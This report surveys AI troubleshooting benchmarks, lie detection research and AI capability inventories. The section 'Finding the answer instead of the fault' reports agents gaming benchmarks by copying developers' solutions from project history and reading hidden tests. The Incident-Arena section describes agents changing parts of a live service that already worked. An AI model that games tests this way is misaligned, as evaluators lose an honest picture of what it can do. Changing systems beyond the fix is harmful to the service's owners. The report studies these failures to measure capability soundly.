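A model repairing software can often check within minutes whether its repair works, unlike a model answering written questions about a failed experiment. Computer systems that people are already using are harder to troubleshoot, because a bad repair may make an outage worse. With a car or a factory machine, a language model usually depends on a person to look, listen and make the repair.

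### Repairing software

SWE-bench, the best-known test of software repair, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplied 850 of them. For each problem, the model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and must edit the code, as it stood before the project's developers dealt with the report, to resolve it.

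The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in two sets. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else.

Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates ignores leap years. It gives one day between 28 February and 1 March 2024, when the answer is two. A model could correct this error by adding a day to every result. The code would then pass a test for that case but fail the older tests on ordinary years.

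In 2023, the best model in the original SWE-bench evaluation solved about 2% of the problems. By early 2026, the leading models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after people had checked them for clear descriptions and fair tests. The checking probably made the set easier, but the rise is too large for that to explain most of it.

Quick, safe feedback helps explain why models improved so much at this kind of troubleshooting. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the right repair on each attempt. If it can check and undo each attempt, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding a working repair within ten independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, but each failure also produces an error message that may show the model where it went wrong. Developers can use the same checks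 to train a model on thousands of bugs, rewarding repairs that pass.

A high score on SWE-bench doesn't show that a model matches human programmers, because the benchmark has no human baseline. Someone fixed each of the bugs it uses, but that person may have known the project for years and taken as long as they liked.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) calls tests overspecified when they require something that isn't in the bug report, such as a function with a particular name.

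OpenAI found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. A programmer who repaired every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, so a model that scores 80% could be close to the ceiling. A model that scores much higher may have guessed what the tests required or memorised it during training.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public problems, has similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used a language model to compare each problem's instructions with its tests and official solution. It then ran four combinations of model and software on every problem, and used another language model to judge whether each failure was the fault of the model or the problem. Researchers repaired some of the 200 problems this process flagged and discarded others, which left 642. Auditors don't fully agree on which problems are fair. *One to More, More to One* (2026) relied on earlier public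 audits instead and removed 113 of the original 731, which left 618.

Tests can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) examined 106 problems in another software benchmark, DeepSWE, and found 36 that gave full marks to the official solution with one piece missing. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 7.8% of all SWE-bench repairs counted as correct despite failing the developers' full set of tests. A published score can be too low because of strict tests or too high because of lenient ones, so just adding a few points won't correct it.

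### Finding the answer instead of the fault

A model can also pass a good test without diagnosing anything. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks. It counts a run as misleading only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it and the agent received credit for the result.

In one SWE-Bench Pro problem, the agent had to enable Open Library, an online library catalogue, to import book records from a new source. The problem's label contained the ID of the developers' solution in the project's public history. The agent downloaded the project, found the solution in its history and copied the files. In another problem, about the automation program Ansible, the solution and the hidden tests were in the agent's workspace. The agent read both and checked that its files were identical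 to the official ones.

An engineer who used a published solution at work would deserve some credit, since there is no point in solving a problem that somebody else has already solved. But this isn't evidence that the engineer could find the cause of a bug that has no published solution.

Shao and colleagues found shortcuts like these in 23 of 106 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of 130 on SWE-Bench Pro. They chose runs that looked suspicious, so we can't tell from these figures how common the problem is. They also relied on a language model, GPT-5.5, to judge the runs. On 53 runs from a science benchmark that people had labelled by hand, it correctly flagged 29 as copied, wrongly flagged two and missed nine.

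To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

Inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it

On the science benchmark, agents often found the research paper that a question came from and copied its answer, which inflated the score from 0.403 to 0.850. The inflation of about 0.447 was more than half of the higher score. The audit includes no such comparison for SWE-bench, where an agent that copied a solution might have been able to write one itself. The audit is good evidence that agents achieved some SWE-bench successes without diagnosing the fault, but copying is unlikely to account for most of the large rise in scores since 2023.

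### Finding the cause of an outage

When a website stops working, the engineers on call have to work back from what users see to the part that failed. This is called root-cause analysis. It is hard partly because one fault can make dozens of healthy programs look broken. Engineers usually have three kinds of record: logs, which are messages that programs write as they run; measurements, such as memory use; and traces, which follow a single request from one program to the next.

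Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) includes an outage in which people get errors from an application's frontend, the part they interact with directly. The application runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. An agent first reads the alerts to find when the trouble began. It then uses traces and logs from that period to narrow the problem down to traffic involving the frontend, and a map of the system to see which programs are affected. Finally, it checks the configuration files and finds the root cause, a network rule that blocks every port on the frontend. Restarting the frontend wouldn't help, because the rule would still block it.

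ITBench-AA has 59 such tasks. An agent scores 0 on a task if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are right. In the example, an agent scores 1 for listing only the network rule, 0.5 for listing the rule and the frontend, and 0 for listing only the frontend.

This scoring penalises agents for confusing symptoms with causes, which they often did more in longer investigations. At the launch in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 steps per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, at 56.2%. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the original benchmark, reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of outage scenarios. The rise from 11.4% to 56.2% doesn't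 measure progress on one task, because the original benchmark required agents to do more than name the cause.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is larger, with 335 failures from a bank, a telecommunications company and an online marketplace. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) explains why the benchmark is difficult. The agent gets about two gigabytes of records covering a 30-minute period, far more than a model can read at once. Depending on the question, it has to identify the faulty component, what went wrong with it, when the fault began (to within a minute), or some combination of these. It solves the case only if every requested answer is right.

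The best system solved 11.3% of the OpenRCA cases in January 2025. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a score of 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Gopal and Krishnan report that a system called RCAFlow solved about 39% overall (40% of the bank's cases, 34% of the marketplace's and 47% of the telecommunications company's). RCAFlow used a collection of advice on handling faults in these systems, and it solved about 12% of the cases without that advice.

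Gopal and Krishnan tested directly whether such knowledge matters. They gave GPT-5.2 the same evidence about 78 marketplace failures each time, and varied the rules it received for telling one kind of fault from another:

| Rules supplied to GPT-5.2 | Cases solved, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Rules based only on fault names and descriptions of the data | 15 |
| Rules written by hand with a coding assistant's help | 19 |
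| Rules drawn from a model's attempts on a twin system, compared with the right answers | 28 |

In all four cases, GPT-5.2 also had to follow a five-step procedure for working through the evidence. When Gopal and Krishnan removed the procedure and supplied no rules, the model solved 22 cases instead of 11, although the difference could be luck. The procedure may have done harm by favouring whichever abnormal signal came first. Experience of a particular system seems to have been more useful than general advice on how to reason, as with the notes that helped a model name errors in laboratory protocols.

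Neither OpenRCA nor ITBench-AA has a human baseline. Engineers might do much better than 56%, especially on systems they know well, or they might struggle to find a cause in two gigabytes of unfamiliar records.

An agent may reach a correct diagnosis partly by guessing. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays recorded outages and checks which facts an agent established while diagnosing them. Fu and colleagues note that agents on this benchmark reached a root-cause accuracy of 0.76, but gathered complete evidence for their conclusion only about half as often (0.38). An engineer deciding whether to shut down a payment system would want both the diagnosis and the evidence for it.

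### Repairing a running system

Fu and colleagues cite research by Qi and colleagues in which models chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62% of the outages they had diagnosed correctly. Their own benchmark, Incident-Arena, tests the repair itself. Each of its 20 tasks has a realistic business application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service, running on Kubernetes with a planted fault. The agent has an hour to find and repair the fault while simulated customers keep using the application.

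For the agent to pass, the service must work normally under continuing traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever set off the fault, without losing data or changing anything the agent had no permission to change. For example, an agent can't pass by deleting a queue of unprocessed orders, even though this would stop the queue's alarm.

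GPT-6 Astra did best, passing about 64% of the time at its most successful setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, but with only 20 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Agents often found the right repair and failed anyway. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 966 of those runs passed. In 340 of the others, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered, more often because the agent hadn't cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicated records, but sometimes because a backlog was still clearing. In another 329 runs, the agent failed a safety check, often because it had gone on to change something that was already working. Agents that made no more changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those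 that kept making changes.

These failures show how much the quality of feedback matters. After editing a program, an agent can run the tests and get a stable result. But when it repairs a live service, errors may continue for several minutes after a correct fix, or an alarm may stop while the damage remains. The agent has to decide whether to wait or try something else, and it can't simply undo an attempt that has corrupted customers' orders.

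Real troubleshooting may be even harder than Incident-Arena. According to *SRE-Marathon* (2026), benchmarks that let agents change a live system usually present one fault episode at a time, while engineers may face several overlapping faults, some introduced by colleagues updating the software.

Incident-Arena compares AI agents only with each other, but *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for databases, has a human baseline. It gives the agent a running database, thousands of measurements that change over time, and faults that spread from one part to another. Fu and colleagues report that professional database administrators safely repaired the faults in 93.4% of its scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

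This is the clearest human lead in any of these tests. It may have shrunk, since newer models do fairly well on a similar benchmark, *DiagDBench* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra scored 56.24 out of 100 and two specialised database tools scored about 20. But the scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, and going from 17.9% to 93.4% would take a very large improvement. Database administrators probably still repair live databases more reliably than AI agents do.

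### Vehicles, appliances and factory machines

A washing machine that won't drain may have a blocked filter, a kinked hose or a dead pump. A language model can list these causes from a one-line description, and may recognise a kinked hose in a photograph. But someone has to pull the machine away from the wall to take the photograph, open the filter without flooding the kitchen and fit the new pump. A robot would need manual skill to do this, which is a separate ability from diagnosing the fault.

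*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) explains why even identifying the fault can be hard. People often describe symptoms incompletely, and repairers rely on tacit knowledge learned from colleagues and from handling machines. For example, an owner might not think to mention that a pump hums, but an experienced repairer might ask, because a hum suggests that the pump has power and is jammed.

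One remedy is to have the model question the user, as in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), where a model acts as technical support. It works through a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the complaint and branches into increasingly specific causes, and asks the user to confirm or rule out each branch until it reaches a fault that somebody can fix directly. This is closer to real troubleshooting than a single written question, but the model relies on the user's answers. If a blocked filter is the fault and the owner says it is clear without opening it, the model will wrongly rule it out.

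Sensors can replace some of the user's observations, but their readings can mislead too. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) points out that in a system with automatic controls, the faulty part may show no abnormal signal. If a cooling valve sticks half open, for instance, its reading may look ordinary while the controller runs a pump unusually hard to compensate. A model that selects the part with the most unusual reading would wrongly identify the pump as faulty. When the list of possible causes included the true one, a short document describing the system helped a language model rank them 7 to 18 percentage points better than the best alternative method.

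A technician may also give the model a mistaken theory along with the measurements. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) includes tests in which researchers give models data from bearings, chemical processing or chip manufacturing, along with an engineer's incorrect suspicion about the fault. These tests are valuable because a model that simply agrees is no help when the engineer is wrong.

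Studies of people using these systems on real equipment offer much weaker evidence than the software benchmarks:

- In *WIP: Chat-Debugging* (2026), a fourth-year undergraduate used GPT-4o to find faults in circuits and programs for university projects.
- *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) asked three people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to rate an assistant's answers to six questions about manufacturing equipment. Two of the questions involved troubleshooting.
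- *Empowering Medical Equipment Sustainability in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes an assistant for technicians who maintain hospital equipment. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to look up error codes and search manuals, and answered in under ten seconds on average.

One student is too few to estimate a success rate. A technician may give a high rating to an answer that sounds right but wouldn't fix the machine, and a fast answer may also be wrong. Two of these studies used models that were already old when the studies appeared in 2026, so poor results would be weak evidence about current systems.

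A better trial would give technicians a set of broken machines, let a randomly chosen half of the technicians consult a model, and measure how long each repair took and how many working parts were replaced. Counting the parts matters because mistakes with equipment are expensive. Ten wrong guesses about a lorry's engine could mean ten unnecessary parts and a week in the garage, while testing as many wrong guesses about a software bug may take only a few minutes of computing. A model could therefore be right as often about engines as about software and still be much less useful to a mechanic than to a programmer.

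## Detecting lies told by people

People often misjudge who is lying, and an investigator who wrongly decides that a witness is lying may help to convict an innocent person. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which a total of 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. On average they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

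In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages, half of which were lies. Each message came from a different speaker and typically lasted 52 seconds. Most judges could see and hear the speaker, but had not watched that person speak beforehand and could not check the story. Outside the laboratory, people often discover lies through a receipt, another witness or a confession. The 54% therefore measures how well people judge strangers by their words and manner, not how often lies go undetected.

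Professional experience makes little difference. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives Bond and DePaulo's average accuracy as 54.51% for groups such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.31% for novices. Luck can explain why a few people do much better in a single experiment. Someone who guesses on 16 messages has about a 4% chance of getting at least 12 right, so one or two people in a group of 41 should score 75% or more without any skill. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, individual scores in Bond and DePaulo's data peaked at about 75%, no higher than guessing could have produced.

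These scores are low partly because liars give little away. *Deceptively simple* describes an earlier review of 158 possible signs of lying, including vocal pitch and the length of a reply. Several signs differed between liars and truth-tellers, but honest people also vary so much, from each other and from one moment to the next, that the signs were almost useless for judging any particular person.

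### Truth bias

People also tend to believe what they hear, which is known as truth bias. Bond and DePaulo's judges accepted about 57% of messages as true, although usually only half were true. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies.

People tend to believe suspects even when they question them face to face. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes an experiment in which 22 interviewers correctly identified 70.7% of innocent suspects but only 39.7% of guilty ones.

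Truth bias affects which mistakes people make more than how many. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes research in which trusting people believed more statements than others, but were neither better nor worse at telling lies from truths. On a test where half the statements are lies, someone who believes every statement scores 50%, as does someone who believes none.

Outside the laboratory, the same person might be right far more often. *In their own words*, a study of victims and near victims of fraud, calls it sensible to presume that a statement is true, since most people tell the truth most of the time. But someone who believes everything never catches a liar, just as someone who takes every comment as sincere never catches sarcasm. Lie detectors therefore need to be scored separately on truths and lies.

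### Programs that judge the words

To build lie-detecting software, researchers usually collect statements labelled as true or false and convert the words into numbers, for example by counting how often each word appears. They then train a model to find patterns that separate the two groups, and use it to classify other statements.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on programs that judge whether people are lying from their words alone. It covers 6,136 models and research up to the end of 2025. It excludes the detection of a language model's own false statements, which is a different task.

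They were able to pool 3,653 of the models, from 161 reports and 97 collections of statements. The average accuracy was 74.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. They adjusted this figure to a test in which half of the statements are lies. It compares well with the averages they cite for other methods:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without training or equipment | 54% |
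| Software that examines one feature of the wording at a time | 55.2% |
| Standard interviews | 56% |
| Looking only for details that someone could verify | 59.7% |
| Scoring a statement by hand against a list of features | 70% |
| Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder | 71% |
| Programs in the 2026 review | 74.4% |

In the hand-scoring methods, Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring, a trained person looks for features that are supposed to be more common in honest accounts, such as sensory detail. The programs are only three or four points more accurate than these methods, but the real difference may be larger. Researchers often tested the hand-scoring methods on the same statements they had used to develop them, which inflates measured accuracy. Fewer than 1% of the programs were tested this way.

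The programs' 20-point lead over unaided people is harder to interpret. Most of the programs had been trained on labelled statements from the same collection they were tested on, whereas Bond and DePaulo's judges had no training and did not know the speakers. Some of the gap may therefore come from training, much as training on the crowd's votes helped a model to pick winning cartoon captions. The people and the programs also judged different statements.

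### Doubtful labels and familiar data

A program can only learn to detect lies if its examples really are lies. Loconte and colleagues found that only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In such a study, participants might describe an object the researchers can also see, or commit a mock crime.

In another 38% of reports, researchers told some participants to lie and trusted them to do so. This can fail, because a person told to invent a holiday may describe a real one from another year. In 26% of reports, the researchers inferred who was lying from other evidence, such as a court's verdict or the impressions of human readers. If those readers are no better than Bond and DePaulo's judges, many of their labels will be wrong, and a program trained on them will learn the same mistakes.

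Loconte and colleagues estimate that, compared with verified lies, accuracy was 5.7 points higher for lies that people were instructed to tell but nobody verified, and 5.2 points lower when the labels came from plausible indirect evidence, such as verdicts. For the weakest labels, they predict an accuracy of 12.8%. That can't be a sensible estimate of skill, since reversing every answer would make such a program right 87% of the time. They warn that nearly all of the weakest labels came from online material not collected for an experiment, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. Their estimates for individual features of the studies are therefore less reliable than the overall average.

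Programs also need to work on statements unlike those they were trained on. Researchers had tested only 23.96% of the models on independent data, where accuracy was about 4.7 points lower. The drop can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which programs that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

A program can also score well on commonly used data without learning to detect lies. A quarter of the reports used a well-known collection of hotel reviews. The genuine ones came from the travel website TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A program could tell them apart by learning differences between the two groups' writing that are unrelated to lying.

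### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that detecting lies from words has an accuracy ceiling of about 70% to 75%. Their main evidence is that the average accuracy of very different methods, including hand-scoring, demanding interviews and 25 years of software, is within or close to that range. More complex software has brought little improvement.

After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues found large language models 1.2 points less accurate than simple statistical models. Older, smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually train specifically for the task, were 3.5 points more accurate than the simple models. Plain word counts did slightly better than numerical representations designed to capture meaning.

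However, an average is not a ceiling. The results varied enormously, and sampling error explains almost none of the variation. On the scale that Loconte and colleagues used for their analysis, the average is 1.07, the variance between collections of statements is 0.29 and the variance between reports is 0.55. About 95% of new studies on new collections should then fall within

1.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.29 + 0.55)

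which converts back to accuracies from about 33% to 95%. Many studies reported accuracies far above 75%. Some of the high scores probably come from flawed collections like the hotel reviews, but to show that there is a ceiling, one would have to show that the high scores disappear in the best studies. The average of good and bad studies together can't settle this.

The evidence about large language models is also thin. The comparison includes 511 of them, but these came from only 12 reports, and researchers had mostly given the models instructions instead of training them to detect lies. The review covers research only up to the end of 2025, so it includes none of the leading models of late 2026. It also didn't directly test whether accuracy had risen over time, because the analysis compares model types, not publication years.

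There is still good reason to expect some limit. Suppose a man says he had dinner with his brother on Monday, when they actually ate together on Tuesday. Everything else in his account can be true, and the wording may not give him away. Loconte and colleagues found only five reports that dealt mainly with lies embedded in a true story, compared with 184 on outright fabrication. The ceiling could therefore be below 70% for everyday lies and much higher than 75% for invented hotel reviews.

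The evidence best supports an average accuracy of 70% to 75% for existing methods, mostly on fabricated statements in English. Loconte and colleagues say only that current research conventions are unlikely to raise this limit. They propose combining the existing collections into one large multilingual dataset and training a general model on it, which would make little sense if they thought the limit was fixed.

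### Asking a language model who is lying

Someone with a suspicious email is more likely to ask a chatbot about it than to train a program on thousands of examples. The chatbot is then in much the same position as Bond and DePaulo's judges, and its results are similar.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes an earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people at detecting lies. The models classified almost every statement as true, even when their instructions encouraged suspicion. They still showed a substantial truth bias when told how many of the statements were lies.

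In August 2026, Markowitz and Levine reported on whether knowledge of deception research helps language models detect lies. They gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, transcripts from court trials, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The instructions for each run summarised one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs, a search program also supplied six passages from publications about the theory. The models made 39,200 judgements in total.

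The passages had no effect on accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The models judged 57.0% of statements true with the passages and 59.7% without. Because the models had a summary of the theory either way, this comparison shows only that reading more about the theory didn't help, not whether the theory itself helps.

The choice of theory had a much larger effect on truth bias. Truth-default theory, which Levine developed, holds that people are usually honest and usually believe each other. The verifiability approach expects honest people to offer details that someone could check, and liars to avoid them. Another approach expects honest accounts to contain more details and complications, while the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of leakage looks for emotions that liars fail to hide. The last column gives truths and lies equal weight:

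| Theory in the instructions | Judged true | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Average of truths and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 50.8% |
| Leakage | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| Verifiability | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 58.9% |
| Details and complications | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 59.7% |

Giving truths and lies equal weight matters because 416 of the 700 statements were true. A program that called every statement true would have scored 59.4%, higher than the models' overall 54.6% and the 58.8% they scored with the most successful theory. With truth-default theory, the models had their second-highest overall accuracy, 57.9%, but could barely tell lies from truths. When truths and lies are weighted equally, the models' results across all seven theories average about 53%.

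Theories about what people say did better than theories about how they look or behave, which is unsurprising in a test that used only text. But most of the theories mainly changed how suspicious the models were. A juror told that witnesses usually lie would likewise catch more lies, but would also disbelieve more honest witnesses.

### Learning from examples

Labelled examples can help more than theory. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave GPT-4o up to ten labelled examples before it judged each new statement. They also fine-tuned two small, openly available models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and an older and much smaller one called RoBERTa. The table shows their accuracy on text:

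| Material | GPT-4o with examples | Better of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 clips from court trials | 79.55% | 75.21% | 76.31% |
| 320 statements about people the speaker liked or disliked | 55.70% | 66.56% | 67.92% |
| 1,600 hotel reviews | 74.50% | 92.25% | 88.10% |

GPT-4o did best on the court collection, where the labels are most doubtful. That collection labels a statement as a lie if the verdict was guilty and as true if it was an acquittal, but courts make mistakes, and a guilty defendant can say many true things. A model may also be picking up signs of how strong the case is, and so predicting the verdict instead of detecting lies.

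The hotel reviews have the problem already described, and Miah and colleagues may have added another by how they chose the examples. GPT-4o scored 74.5% when its examples were the reviews most similar to the one it had to judge. When that review was fake, about seven of the ten most similar reviews were fake too, so their labels were a clue to the answer. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy fell to 68.4%.

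GPT-4o was barely better than guessing on the statements about people, where researchers had told the speakers when to lie. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 67%, but the newer models did no better than RoBERTa.

The models' explanations suggest that some errors came from treating vagueness as a sign of lying. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in judging 16 of the statements about people. It labelled all 16 as lies, but 11 were true. One speaker said that friends had stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason", without explaining what it was. People often talk like this about their friends, so vagueness is a poor sign of lying in conversation, though it may be a better one in court.

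### Video, polygraphs and border checks

Seeing the speaker has not helped language models much. Miah and colleagues gave two video-capable models the court and personal recordings, without transcripts or examples, and the models were right 50% to 52% of the time. One described a woman in court as composed, with minimal hand gestures, although human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. The models may miss such movements because they sample few frames. One model was trained on two frames per second, while Miah and colleagues' conventional image-analysis programs used ten.

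One of those conventional programs, trained on the court videos, reached 82% from the pictures alone. The same type of program reached only 54% when trained and tested on the recordings about people. Miah and colleagues suggest that speakers told to lie can hide the signs that appear in court. Another possibility is that the court videos, which consist of only 121 clips labelled using verdicts, contain accidental patterns that a program can exploit.

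How often a model judges people to be lying can also depend on the setting. Markowitz and Levine report that in their 2025 study, Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly judged people giving opinions about friends to be honest, but mostly judged people in videos of interrogations about cheating to be lying. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

Polygraphs record bodily reactions, such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, rather than words. But an honest person who fears being disbelieved may react the same way as a liar. Markowitz and Levine say that many studies of polygraphs, facial analysis, eye tracking and brain scans have produced mixed or middling results.

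Miah and colleagues mention border security as another use for lie detection. A system that assesses travellers by their faces or voices would have to work on people who are tired, nervous about missing a connection or speaking a foreign language. Accuracy differed so much between the court videos and the personal recordings that a good result in one setting is weak evidence that a system would work at an airport.

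### When lies are rare

Even a system that kept its accuracy in a new setting would run into a problem with base rates. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that a program is right about 74.4% of the lies and 74.4% of the truths:

Lies flagged = 50 × 0.744 ≈ 37

Truths flagged = 950 × 0.256 ≈ 243

Share of flags that are right = 37 ÷ (37 + 243) ≈ 13%

The program detects about three-quarters of the lies, but 87% of the people it flags are telling the truth. It would need to classify 95% of both lies and truths correctly for half of the people it flags to be lying. At a border where only one traveller in 1,000 lies, a program with 74.4% accuracy would flag about 344 honest travellers for every liar it detected.

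Unaided people would do worse. At the rates Bond and DePaulo found, they would catch 24 of the 50 lies and wrongly accuse 367 truth-tellers, so only 6% of their accusations would be right. Accusing people at random would be almost as accurate, since 5% of the statements are lies. In daily life, though, people probably accuse others far less often than in an experiment about lying.

Real programs also have trouble when the numbers of lies and truths are uneven. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of statements are of one kind, the average program is right 83.6% of the time. A program that always gave the more common answer would be right 90% of the time.

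A program with many false alarms can still be useful if its flags lead only to a quick check. An insurer might ask for receipts from the 280 customers whose claims the program flagged, and would find 37 of the 50 false claims without checking the other 720 customers. Rejecting all 280 claims would be much harder to defend, because 243 of them were honest.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made an accurate program's results worse by overruling it, and others in which people relied on a program too much. A reviewer who sees only the same statement may do little better than chance at deciding which flags are wrong, and new evidence, such as the receipts, would help far more.

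Beating unaided people is therefore a low standard. Trained programs probably meet it on statements like those they learned from, but a language model given no examples may not. A skilled investigator would be harder to beat, because an investigator can choose what to ask and a program that reads the finished transcript cannot. For example, if the police know that a suspect's car was near the crime scene, they can ask where the car was that evening before revealing what they know.

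## Inventories of which human abilities machines have matched

Some researchers have tried to list human abilities systematically and score machines on each one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published one such inventory in 2025. *A Definition of AGI*, from the same year, is another. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities.

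### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD has scales for nine abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes five-level scales for scoring AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs reliably.

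The OECD rated AI at level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 on the other five, which include problem solving and handling objects.

These ratings describe the whole field, so one system may reach a level that another could not. The OECD relied on experts' judgement to rate social interaction and creativity, which lack the decades of formal tests that exist for language and vision. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one scale may be a greater achievement than a 3 on another.

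The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, before the release of GPT-5 and later systems. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. A paper by the OECD (2026) uses the scales to compare AI's abilities with what different occupations require, and finds some jobs most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the paper introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index". Any gap calculated from the 2024 ratings would now be too wide wherever AI has improved.

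### Ten domains from a theory of intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at others, the tests probably draw on a shared ability.

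According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out six physical or sensory abilities and builds ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and the maximum score of 100 represents a well-educated adult who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than having a university degree.

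The ten points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (working out a rule from examples), two for deduction, two for theory of mind, one for planning and one for adaptation. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps would know that the crisps inside are mouldy. To test adaptation, the examiner has the test-taker sort cards by a secret rule and says only whether each choice is right or wrong. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind and none for adaptation.

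| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

There is no official set of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the descriptions and whatever tests are best at the time, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

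The totals also depend on choices that the theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists several, including how much each domain counts, what memory aids a system may use and how to combine the scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), for example, gives half the weight to sensing and moving and half to quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. GPT-5 scored 10, 7, 4 and 10 in the four closest domains above, an average of 78%. If it gets zero for sensing and moving because it has no body, its total falls to 39%.

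Adding up the scores also lets strength in one domain hide a complete failure in another. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be severely limited, and recommends reporting all ten scores. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

In August 2026 the summary on the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave GPT-5's score as the latest. Newer models would probably score higher in on-the-spot reasoning, given their progress on puzzles with unstated rules. They can't score higher in mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, even though the best models have since improved greatly. The list measures how close a machine comes to matching an educated adult, not how far it exceeds one.

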